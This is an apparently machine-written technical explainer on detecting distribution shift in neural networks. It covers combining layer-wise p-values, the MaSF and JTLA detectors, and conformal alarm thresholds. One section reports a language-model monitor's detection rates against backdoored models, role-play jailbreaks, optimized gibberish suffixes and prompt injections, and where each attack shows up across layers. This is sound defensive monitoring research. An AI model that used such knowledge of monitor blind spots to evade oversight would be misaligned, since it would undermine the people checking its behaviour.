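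Learned weights could solve this problem by giving uninformative layers a weight near zero. Lee and colleagues fitted theirs by logistic regression on a small sample of OOD images, which an operator rarely has. They also tried fitting the weights on adversarial examples, which are ordinary images altered slightly to fool the network. For the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, where OOD images had given a detection rate of 96.4%, *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate of 75.8% with adversarial examples.

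Still, the OOD examples need not match the eventual shift exactly. Raghuram and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector's weights on OOD images from half the available classes and tested it on the other half. The detector outperformed their own method, which used no OOD examples.

### Correlated layers

The p-values in the table are calculated as if the layers varied independently, but each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. An unusually dark photograph that raises the distance at layer 1 will often raise it at layers 2 and 3 as well.

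The Mahalanobis distance over the layer scores takes this into account. For independent layers, photograph A's squared distance is 2.0² + 1.75² + 1.5² = 9.31, and 2.5% of ordinary photographs would lie at least as far out. Now suppose that every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.8. The variance is then 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 in the direction where all three scores rise together, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in every direction at right angles to it. Photograph A deviates almost entirely in the shared direction, which accounts for 9.19 of the 9.31. Its squared distance becomes

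9.19 / 2.6 + 0.125 / 0.2 = 4.16

and the p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.245. About one ordinary photograph in four is at least this unusual.

The same correlation raises the p-value of the average from 0.0012 to 0.030 and the p-value of Fisher's statistic from 0.0035 to about 0.03. Layer 1 alone had a p-value of 0.023, so the other two layers added no evidence. An operator who looked up Fisher's statistic in the standard chi-squared table would think photograph A was nearly ten times rarer than it is.

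The Mahalanobis distance changes more than the average does because it measures deviations in every direction, while the average measures only how high the scores are overall. This makes the distance good at detecting when the layers' scores stop rising and falling together. If the layers are independent, an input with z-scores of 2, 0 and 0 is unremarkable, with a p-value of 0.26. With correlations of 0.8, its squared distance is 13.8 and its p-value 0.003, because ordinary photographs that score high at layer 1 nearly always score high at the others too. Switching the sign of every score leaves the distance unchanged, so a photograph with scores of −2.0, −1.75 and −1.5 gets the same distance as photograph A, even though it is closer to the calibration mean than usual at every layer.

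A monitor can avoid assumptions about dependence between layers by recalibrating the combined score. It computes the score for a sample of ordinary inputs and ranks each new score among them. This step is needed even when each layer's p-values are correct. With three independent layers, the smallest p-value falls below 0.05 for 14% of ordinary inputs, and with 32 layers for 81%. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) combines two statistics by taking the larger of their ranks, and the result did not match the intended false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 test images until the method recalibrated it. Leonard Tippett's standard formula for independent tests was only slightly too cautious in that case.

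Other rules guarantee that the false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit, however the layers' p-values depend on one another, and they need no second round of calibration. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses several from the statisticians Vovk and Wang. One multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers, another doubles the arithmetic mean, and a third multiplies the geometric mean by *e*, about 2.72. For photograph A these give 0.068, 0.086 and 0.107, so none would raise an alarm at 5%. Because the rules have to allow for the worst possible dependence, they are less able to detect drift when the actual dependence is mild.

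Gupta and colleagues applied such rules to two medical language models built on Llama 2. At layers 7, 15 and 22, they measured how many of the most active units they had to switch off before the model's answer changed, on the theory that answers to unfamiliar questions change more easily. The combined p-values separated OOD questions from ordinary ones better than the alternatives they tested, although layer 7 alone came close. The false alarm rate stayed within the limit at every threshold for the eye-care model but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds for the mental-health model.

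Raghuram and colleagues account for dependence between layers in the score itself. Their method, JTLA, finds each input's nearest neighbors at every layer and measures how far the neighbors' classes depart from the usual mix for the predicted class. One version computes p-values for single layers and pairs of layers, then combines them all with Fisher's method. A pair's p-value is the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high at both layers. Pairs are optional for deep networks because their number grows quickly, reaching 496 for a network with 32 layers. Another version needs no combination rule because it treats an input's layer scores as one point and ranks that point's distance to neighboring points among the distances for ordinary inputs.

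Haroush and colleagues object that JTLA's combined value is not a true p-value, because Fisher's rule assumes independence and the layers are dependent. This is a problem for anyone who reads the value as a probability, but less so for raising alarms, because JTLA sets its threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs.

### MaSF: maximum, Simes and Fisher

Haroush and colleagues' own detector chains three of these operations. They named it MaSF, for Max-Simes-Fisher, after its three reductions:

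1. **Spatial reduction.** MaSF takes each channel's maximum over its grid and converts it to a p-value, using images of the predicted class as the reference. The test is two-sided, so unusually low maxima count too.
2. **Channel reduction.** Simes's rule combines the channel p-values within each layer. MaSF then converts the result to a p-value again, so that layers with many channels do not dominate.
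3. **Layer reduction.** Fisher's rule combines the layer p-values. MaSF ranks the resulting statistic among those of ordinary images instead of looking it up in the chi-squared table.

The tests covered two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. Testing each of the six networks on three OOD sets gave 18 combinations. On average, MaSF detected 96.4% of OOD images while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Replacing the maximum with the mean lowered the detection rate to 91.1%. Simes's rule for both channels and layers gave 95.3%, and Fisher's rule for channels with Simes's for layers gave 90.1%.

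Fisher's rule works better across layers, which suggests that an abnormality persists from layer to layer. Simes's rule works better across channels. Haroush and colleagues suggest that either few channels respond or the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher's rule gains little from adding them up. Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. A random tenth of the channels in each layer still gave a detection rate of 95.2%, which would be unlikely if only a few channels responded.

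Using every layer made a large difference. The best single-layer result was 64.7%, but Haroush and colleagues tested single layers only near the end of the network, so an earlier one might have done better. Two of the OOD sets were also resized photographs. Resizing can leave fine-grained traces that early layers detect easily, so the benchmark probably overstates how much using every layer would help on natural images.

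On the ResNets, MaSF detected an average of 97.7% of OOD images, compared with 94.8% for the Gram-matrix detector. It did less well on the DenseNets, where it averaged 95.2%, about the same as the Gram-matrix detector's 95.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and house numbers as the OOD set, the Gram-matrix detector detected more OOD images on DenseNet, 89.3% compared with MaSF's 83.7%.

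The likely cause is correlation between layers. A DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to many later layers, and Haroush and colleagues found that even distant layers had correlated scores. In the ResNets, the correlation faded quickly with distance. When layers correlate, Fisher's statistic varies more on ordinary images because the sum counts the same chance deviation many times. MaSF's final ranking step keeps the false alarm rate correct by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more OOD images. Haroush and colleagues tried to reduce the variance by grouping layers with low mutual correlation, applying Fisher's rule within each group and Simes's rule across the groups. This improved the results only marginally.

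### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

The language-model monitor by Min and colleagues, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints (LCF), handles correlation between layers with a Mahalanobis distance. It works as follows.

1. LCF computes the change in the last token's vector *h* from one layer to the next:

   *δ*ₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ

2. It scores each change by its diagonal distance from the calibration mean:

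   *s*ₗ = ‖(*δ*ₗ − *μ*ₗ) / *σ*ₗ‖

   Here *μ*ₗ and *σ*ₗ are the means and SDs of the units over 200 clean prompts.

3. It converts each *s*ₗ to a z-score, as in the three-layer example.

4. It combines the layers' z-scores with a Mahalanobis distance. The Ledoit-Wolf formula, which chooses the amount of shrinkage from the sample, stabilizes the covariance matrix.

5. To set the threshold, it leaves out each clean prompt in turn, refits the matrix on the other 199 and scores the prompt that it left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the 200 scores.

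LCF uses its small calibration set to estimate the covariance between layers. For 32 layers, the covariance matrix has only 528 distinct entries, which can be estimated reasonably well from 200 prompts with some shrinkage. LCF ignores correlations between units because estimating them would take far more than 200 prompts. Scoring a prompt adds less than 0.1% to the model's running time.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on 14 backdoored versions of each of four models. They compared LCF with a variant of it that uses only the third-from-last layer.

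| Model | Backdoor prompts missed: all layers | Missed: one layer | False alarms: all layers | False alarms: one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each had one version, out of 14, that misbehaved even on clean prompts, which left LCF little to detect. Excluding those two versions, the all-layer miss rates fall to 4.2% and 1.3%.

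On unmodified models, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts that end in a machine-optimized string of gibberish. It flagged every prompt injection written as ordinary text. When the injection was code hidden in a programming question, detection ranged from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Among plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak, LCF flagged 27% on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B.

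The average false-alarm rates in the table are above the 10% target, and the rates in the jailbreak tests were 13% to 22%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but a 90th percentile estimated from 200 scores typically misses its target by only about two percentage points, and it should err in both directions, whereas the average was too high on all four models. Step 5 may contribute, because it refits the layer covariance matrix without the left-out prompt but still uses the unit means and SDs from step 2, which include it. This slightly lowers that prompt's score, and therefore the threshold.

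The all-layer version also performed worse than one layer in some cases. On Llama-3-8B, it missed 12% and 30% of the prompts for two backdoors that make the model refuse requests, while the single layer missed 1.0% and 0.5%. When one layer holds nearly all the evidence, the other 31 mostly add noise. But the same single-layer rule missed 70% of the prompts for one backdoor on Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence lay in the middle of the network. Using all layers guards against a bad choice of layer, but it causes more false alarms and some missed detections.

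### Whether more layers help

Researchers studying image and text classifiers disagree even about which single layer is best. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested seven families of vision models and found that the last layer was usually best. They passed each layer's activations through the network's final stage and used the top class probability as the score. That final stage was trained on the last layer's activations, so the test may disadvantage earlier layers.

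Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed a free energy score directly from each layer's activations. The best hidden layer beat the logits in 16 of 24 test setups. However, they chose that layer using the OOD data, so the result is an upper limit that operators can't count on reaching. At some layers, OOD images scored lower than ordinary ones, and the comparison used whichever direction worked. If a monitor averaged the scores across layers, these reversed scores would cancel out the others.

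For text, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found that the last layer was rarely best.

Adding a few well-chosen layers to the last one seems to improve detection. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the scores of every possible subset that included the last layer. The largest gains came from three to six layers, and more layers tended to add redundancy or noise. Detection got worse as the subsets grew for some larger models, including the biggest version of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compared the last three stages of several image classifiers with the final stage alone. It measured how closely the direction of an input's activations matched the average for each class, and the three stages together did better on all three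 benchmarks. Weighting the stages equally worked better than giving any one of them extra weight.

The evidence for combining all layers is weaker in vision than in text. Darrin and colleagues tried many rules for combining layer scores, from the mean and the minimum to standard anomaly detectors trained on the vector of scores. On more than 186 pairs of ordinary and OOD text collections, the best rule came close to the best single layer chosen in hindsight. Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies of all layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier in three ways, and none beat the logits on average. The next table gives AUROCs for the logits, the best hidden layer chosen in hindsight, and a Mahalanobis distance over all layers.

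| OOD images | Logits | Best hidden layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| House numbers | 0.918 | 0.985 | 0.943 |
| Textures | 0.895 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.637 |
| Similar objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.660 |

A score combining all the layers detected digits, house numbers and textures better than the logits did. These images look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On scenes and on objects similar to CIFAR-10's, the combined score was not far above chance. An average over the five sets would hide this difference, and so would a benchmark made up only of very different images.

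Gul and colleagues' method, which uses only three stages, has the same weakness. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it missed 5.9% of house numbers, while a simple check of output confidence missed 19.2%. It missed 50.3% of CIFAR-100 images, slightly more than the confidence check's 46.3%.

### Why the best layer depends on the shift

The early layers of an image network respond to edges, colors and fine texture, and the later ones to parts and whole objects. Fog on the lens changes the edges in a photograph of a cat, so early layers respond to it strongly. An airplane in sharp focus has ordinary edges, so its difference from cats and dogs may appear only in later layers. Guglielmo and Masana's measurements fit this account. The best layers for detecting new classes tended to be late in the network, while early layers were good candidates for detecting damaged images. When fog was added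 to CIFAR-10 photographs, detection using the logits had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.967 for the best hidden layer.

Min and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, though they call the evidence preliminary. Most jailbreaks caused their largest deviations in the first few layers, where odd wording disturbs the initial processing. Prompt injections caused theirs in the middle layers. Deviations from backdoors peaked anywhere from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the type of attack, but mostly in the later half.

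An operator who knew which shift to expect could choose layers suited to it. For instance, Haroush and colleagues got better results on OOD images similar to the training data when they gave the last layer more weight. But no choice is best for every shift, and they cite a 1954 result by the statistician Allan Birnbaum in support of this.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose layers using only ordinary images. For each candidate subset, they averaged each image's scores across the layers, made a histogram of the averages and measured its entropy, which is low when the scores cluster together. They then used the subset with the lowest entropy. On one version of CLIP, this cut the average miss rate at 5% false alarms from 42.3% to 30.7%. The miss rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5% for textures, but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for SUN, a collection of scenes. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection,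 since a layer that gave every input the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem for several networks instead of several layers. It argues that any fixed weighting will do poorly on at least one type of shift, so it uses whichever network gives the smallest p-value for each input. Applied to layers, this is the maximum rule and has the same drawback. To keep false alarms at 5% with 32 independent layers, each layer could flag only 0.16% of ordinary inputs, so a moderate deviation at the layer that responds to the shift would go undetected. For long-term monitoring, Haroush and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of maintaining a set of specialized detectors and adding to it as new kinds of OOD input appear.

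## Setting the alarm threshold from a calibration set

Operators rarely have examples of the shift they will face, so they usually choose a false alarm rate they can accept, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of ordinary inputs exceed.

### Why textbook cut-offs fail

The quickest method is to assume that the scores follow a known distribution and take the cut-off from a table. Under a normal distribution, 5% of scores lie more than 1.645 SDs above the mean. But distance scores can't fall below zero, and they often have a long upper tail. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, the normal cut-off for 5% would flag 7.1% of ordinary inputs, the cut-off for 1% would flag 3.6%, and the cut-off for 0.1% would flag 1.7%, which is 17 times the target. The relative error is largest for strict thresholds because they depend on the far tail, and the mean and SD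 are a poor guide to its shape.

TheTextbook threshold for the squared Mahalanobis distance comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per unit. It assumes that the true mean and covariance matrix are known, so it can fail badly when they are estimated, even if the activations are normally distributed. For a layer of 100 units, ordinary inputs should have an average squared distance of 100, and only 5% should exceed 124. If the mean and covariance matrix are estimated from a calibration set of 200 inputs, the average for new ordinary inputs rises to 204, because the estimated matrix understates the smallest variances and the distance divides by them. About 99% of ordinary inputs would then exceed 124 and raise an alarm.

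Correlated layers cause a similar error in the chi-squared cut-off for Fisher's statistic. With three layers and correlations of 0.8, a cut-off meant to flag 5% of ordinary inputs would flag about 11%.

### A threshold based on ranks

Ranks avoid the problem because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution. The operator runs *n* ordinary inputs through the finished monitor and sorts their drift scores from smallest to largest. For a target false alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

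*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

and the monitor flags any input that scores higher.

In the three-layer example, each layer's mean, covariance matrix and scale came from 199 photographs. Suppose the operator collects another 199 ordinary photographs to set the threshold. With a target of 5%, *k* is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If the drift score is Fisher's statistic and this threshold is 16.9, photograph A's score of 19.4 raises an alarm.

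The conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = (1 + the number of threshold inputs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If five of the 199 photographs score 19.4 or more, photograph A has a p-value of 6/200, or 0.03. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that flagging every input with a p-value of at most *α* is equivalent to using the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold. A photograph's score exceeds the 190th smallest exactly when no more than nine of the 199 score at least as high, which makes its p-value at most 10/200, or 0.05. A photograph that scores higher than all 199 gets the minimum p-value of 1/200, or 0.005.

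The proof that the false alarm rate is at most *α* relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the threshold inputs and a new ordinary input does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws from a fixed pool.

If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new ordinary photograph's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when ranked with the other 199. It causes a false alarm only if its rank is 191 or higher, which happens with probability 10/200, or 5%. In general, the probability is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), and rounding *k* up keeps this at or below *α*. Ties can only lower the probability, because the monitor flags an input only if its score is strictly above the threshold. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference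 Data* that, without ties, the probability is also never more than 1/(*n* + 1) below *α*.

The "+ 1" in these formulas counts the new input, and it matters most for small samples. With 20 threshold inputs and a 5% target, the formula puts the threshold at the highest score, for a false alarm rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A threshold at the second-highest score would have 1 in 20 of the threshold inputs (5%) above it, but a new ordinary input would exceed it with probability 2 in 21, for a false alarm rate of 9.5%. With fewer than 19 inputs, *k* is larger than *n*, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm at a 5% target. A 1% target needs at least 99 inputs, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

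### An average over calibration sets

The 5% false-alarm rate in the proof is an average over many calibration sets, each used to compute a threshold and test one new ordinary input. In practice, an operator draws one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for months. If the inputs in that set happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low for that whole period.

The size of this effect doesn't depend on the score. For each threshold photograph, take the share of all ordinary photographs that would score higher. Without ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The actual false alarm rate is the share that belongs to the 190th smallest score, which makes it the tenth smallest of 199 independent uniform numbers. That quantity follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution, with a mean of 5% and an SD of

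√(*α*(1 − *α*) / (*n* + 2)) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 201) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

In 90% of calibration sets, the actual rate lies between about 2.8% and 7.8%. It is above the 5% target in 46% of them.

More data narrows the spread, but halving it takes about four times as many inputs. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this effect for a monitor that detects adversarial images by checking whether a network's layers are consistent with one another. They drew 100 random samples of each size from a pool of 5,000 ordinary images, set a 5% threshold from each sample, and measured the false alarm rate on another 5,000 images. The predicted SDs in the table come from the formula above.

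| Threshold inputs | Predicted SD (points) | Measured SD (points) | Rate exceeded by 1 sample in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 8.3% |
| 250 | 1.37 | 1.17 | 7.0% |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 6.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 5.8% |

The measured spread is smaller than predicted, most clearly at 2,500, probably because large samples from a pool of 5,000 overlap heavily.

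An operator who can't accept a 46% chance of exceeding the target false alarm rate can choose a higher threshold. With 199 inputs, using the 194th smallest score instead of the 190th reduces that chance to about 6%. The average rate drops to 3%, but the monitor also detects fewer OOD inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates et al., 2021) adjusts the p-values to get the same kind of protection.

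### Separate data for the score and the threshold

The proof requires the monitor to score the new input and the threshold inputs in the same way. This condition fails if the threshold inputs were also used to fit the score, because fitting makes them look more ordinary than new inputs. In the example with 100 units and 200 calibration inputs, the squared distances average 99.5 for the calibration inputs and 204 for new ordinary inputs. A threshold that flagged 5% of the calibration inputs would flag more than 99% of new ordinary inputs.

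Yun and colleagues therefore divide their ordinary data into three parts:

1. **Fit the score.** They trained the monitor's components on 40,000 images. Some of these components reconstruct earlier layers' activations from the last layer's.
2. **Fit the scaling.** The monitor produces two scores, one for the hidden layers and one for the output. Another 5,000 images put them on a common scale before the monitor combines them.
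3. **Set the threshold.** A further 5,000 images supplied the ranks.

On 5,000 images that played no part in any of these steps, the monitor flagged 5.58%, which is within chance of the 5% target.

The third part must be separate for the guarantee to hold, but the first two need not be separated as strictly. Haroush and colleagues computed their channel p-values from the network's training images, which biased the p-values equally for the threshold images and new images. When they set the final threshold on held-out images, the p-values of further ordinary images were uniform, as the theory predicts, and detection was not much worse than when they reused the training images throughout.

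Comparing several versions of a monitor on the threshold set also breaks the separation. If an operator tries five choices of layers and keeps the one whose threshold looks best, the choice of score depends on the threshold inputs, so the proof no longer applies.

An operator with only 200 prompts may not want to split them, because using half for the threshold leaves 100 to fit the score and raises the standard deviation of the false alarm rate to about 2.2 percentage points. Leave-one-out uses every prompt for both purposes by scoring each one with a monitor fitted to the other 199. The deployed monitor is fitted to all 200 and is nearly identical to these, so the threshold is usually close to correct. But the exact guarantee no longer holds, and every fitted quantity must be refitted each time a prompt is left out. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints did not refit all of them.

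A third method, full conformal prediction, restores the exact average. For each new input, it adds the input to the calibration set, refits the score on all *n* + 1 inputs, so that each influences the score in the same way, and ranks the new input among them. Refitting a mean and a covariance matrix takes little computation, because a short formula updates them for one added input, but refitting is impractical for anything that needs training.

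Full conformal prediction can still fail on individual calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which nearly every new input triggers a false alarm with about 5% of calibration sets, and almost none do with the rest. The average false-alarm rate is the guaranteed 5%, but an operator with a bad set would have a useless monitor. The construction is artificial, and ordinary scores may behave well. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of inputs prevents this problem for any score, provided the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

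### Why most alarms can be false

Even if the threshold achieves its intended false alarm rate of 5%, nearly all alarms can be false when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD and the monitor detects 90% of OOD inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 90 of the 100 OOD inputs raise an alarm, and so do 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. Similarly, a p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of ordinary inputs score at least as high, not that the input has a 97% chance of being OOD. That chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

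For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. The operator would need at least 1,109 threshold inputs to set such a threshold. With 199, the strictest possible threshold is the highest score, which ordinary inputs exceed 0.5% of the time on average. The operator would then get about 500 false alarms along with the 90 real ones. Bashari and colleagues similarly note that detecting rare outliers requires p-values that only a large calibration set can provide.

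Raising the threshold also lowers the detection rate. On a basic adversarial attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier, Yun and colleagues detected 86.8% of the altered images at a 5% false alarm rate and 57.7% at 1%. If 1 image in 1,000 were an attack, the stricter threshold would raise the share of alarms that were real attacks from 1.7% to 5.5%, but it would miss about 42% of attacks. The right threshold depends on how much effort it takes to check an alarm and how much harm a missed attack would do.

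### Controlling false discoveries over many inputs

When inputs arrive in batches, the operator can instead control the share of flagged inputs that are ordinary. Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion and its average the false discovery rate. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In a batch of *m* inputs, a p-value cut-off of *t* flags at most about *mt* ordinary inputs on average. Dividing *mt* by the number of inputs flagged estimates the false discovery proportion. The procedure uses the highest cut-off at which this estimate is no more than the chosen limit. If a cut-off of 0.01 flags 100 inputs out of 1,000, about 10 of them should be ordinary, so the estimate is 10%.

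The procedure uses a looser cut-off when many inputs in the batch have small p-values, and a stricter one when few do, in which case it may flag nothing.

All the p-values in a batch come from the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive, meaning roughly that the p-values tend to be small together, and that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit. But the dependence invalidates the chi-squared cut-off for Fisher's statistic when the p-values of many inputs are combined to test a whole batch.

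Small calibration sets limit this method severely. With 199 threshold inputs, the lowest useful p-value cut-off is 0.005, which allows for five false alarms in a batch of 1,000. To keep the estimated share of false alarms among flagged inputs at 10%, at least 50 inputs would have to score higher than every threshold input. A single OOD input could therefore never be flagged on its own, however unusual it was. That would take 9,999 threshold inputs.

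The false discovery rate is an average, so the proportion of false alarms in a particular batch can be much higher than the limit. The guarantee also no longer holds if the operator sees too few alarms at a 5% limit and switches to 10%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) address both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. Their bounds on the proportion of false alarms hold at every cut-off at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the operator can look at the results before choosing a cut-off.

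For ordinary inputs, the joint distribution of the p-values depends only on the number of threshold inputs and the size of the batch, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers, without using the network. Song and colleagues simulate many batches, count how many p-values fall below each cut-off, and find a curve that the counts stay under in 90% of the simulations. If the curve's value is 25 at a cut-off of 0.01 and the monitor flags 100 inputs there, at most 25% of them are false alarms. If it flags only 30, the bound is 83%, which is much less useful. They tighten the bound further by using the fact that loosening a cut-off can't add more false alarms than flagged inputs.

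### One threshold or several

A single threshold controls the overall false alarm rate on ordinary inputs, which can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of a support bot's users write in English and 10% in Spanish. If the false alarm rate is 3% for English prompts and 23% for Spanish ones, the overall rate is 5%.

The operator can fix this by using the rank rule to set a separate threshold for each group, and the same proof then holds within each one. Every group needs its own calibration inputs. An SD of 1.5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate requires 199 inputs per group, or 398 for two language groups, 1,990 for a ten-class classifier, and 199,000 for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. Collecting enough inputs is hardest for rare groups. If only 1 prompt in 100 is in Spanish, a random sample has to contain about 19,900 prompts to include 199 Spanish ones.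 Pooling small groups that have similar scores reduces the number of inputs needed but gives up the separate guarantee for each group.

The monitor must also identify which group a new input belongs to. This is easy when the group is a user's language setting but harder when it is an image's class, since the network has to predict the class. Haroush and colleagues give two solutions. The first computes a p-value against every class and keeps the largest, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the image is unusual for all of them. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit, but the monitor misses an OOD image that resembles any one class.

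The second uses only the predicted class. If the threshold inputs are sorted by their true classes, the false alarm rate can rise to

*α* × (share classified correctly) + (share misclassified)

For a classifier with 95% accuracy and a target of 5%, this upper limit is 9.75%. Grouping the threshold inputs by predicted class, as the monitor does with new inputs, removes the discrepancy.

Setting a separate threshold for each class needs less data than fitting a separate score for each class. Haroush and colleagues tried giving each class its own covariance matrix on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor detected none of the images in three out-of-distribution sets, compared with 22.9%, 87.6% and 90.1% when the classes shared one matrix.

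### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee on the false alarm rate depends on these conditions:

- The operator fixes the score, the choice of layers, the scaling and the target rate before looking at the threshold inputs' scores.
- The threshold inputs are exchangeable with the ordinary inputs that arrive later. A sample that represents ordinary use poorly, or that contains OOD inputs, can violate this.
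- For the Beta distribution, the inputs are also independent draws from a single distribution. Two hundred prompts from ten long conversations tell an operator much less than 200 prompts from different users.
- With several thresholds, the monitor assigns threshold inputs and new inputs to groups by the same rule.

None of these conditions concerns OOD inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover detection. A monitor that gave every input a random drift score would meet all the conditions. With 199 threshold inputs, its false alarm rate and detection rate would both average exactly 5%.

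## When the calibration set does not represent the inputs in deployment

A rank-based threshold keeps the average false alarm rate within the target only if the calibration inputs and new ordinary inputs are exchangeable. Running the monitor on its own calibration set can't test whether they are. With 199 calibration inputs used to set the threshold and a 5% target, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, so nine inputs (4.5%) exceed it no matter where the inputs came from.

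Most faults in a calibration set cause extra false alarms. Contamination usually does the opposite and makes the monitor too quiet.

| Fault | Usual effect on false alarms | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing group | Too many | One group produces most of the alarms |
| Wrong proportions | Too many or too few | The total is off target, though each group's own rate is steady |
| Old data | Too many | The alarm rate climbs as the set ages |
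| Contamination | Too few | OOD inputs turn up among the highest calibration scores |
| Over-cleaning | Too many | Unusual but legitimate inputs raise alarms |
| Duplicates or dependent samples | Too many, or unpredictable | Different batches of sources give very different thresholds |
| Reused training data | Too many | Fresh ordinary inputs score higher than the calibration inputs |

### A missing group

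Suppose a support bot gets 80% of its prompts from a website and 20% from a mobile app, but the operator collects calibration prompts only from the website. The monitor flags 5% of ordinary website prompts, as intended. Mobile prompts are shorter and have more typos, and it flags 30% of those. The overall false alarm rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

while the calibration report still says 5%. Out of 1,000 ordinary prompts, the website produces 40 alarms and the app 60. Counting alarms by source exposes the problem quickly, provided the logs record the source.

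Collecting more calibration data from the same source doesn't correct the mismatch. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, showed this with simulated particle collisions. Physicists looking for a new particle in one mass range often calibrate on collisions from neighboring ranges. The mean score of ordinary collisions was almost the same in the two regions, at 0.283 and 0.292, yet a threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary collisions flagged 8.7% of them in the range of interest. The rate stayed near 8.7% as the calibration set grew from 100 collisions to 380,000. Their score came from a classifier trained to tell the ranges apart, which they chose as a stress test, so other scores would probably show a smaller error.

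Yun and colleagues deliberately left groups out of the calibration set, calibrating on ordinary photographs altered in only one way and then testing on photographs altered in other ways. The table shows averages over 12 combinations of dataset and network, with a 5% target. The score in this test compares each altered photograph with its original, which a deployed monitor couldn't do.

| Calibration photographs | Cropped photographs flagged | Mirrored photographs flagged | Noisy photographs flagged | Attacks detected |
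|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Mirrored only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 97.8% |
| Noisy only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| All three | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Calibrating on all three kinds of photograph brought every false alarm rate close to 5%. It detected fewer attacks than calibrating on cropped or mirrored photographs alone, but those calibrations produced false alarm rates above 20% on other ordinary photographs.

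### A limit on the extra false alarms

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. A score above the threshold is one such event. If *d* is the distance between the scores of ordinary inputs from the calibration source and those of ordinary inputs in deployment, and all the inputs are independent, then

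false alarm rate ≤ *α* + *d*

In the support-bot example, mobile prompts make up 20% of traffic, so *d* can't be more than 0.2 and the false alarm rate can't be more than 25%. The actual rate of 10% means *d* is at least 0.05.

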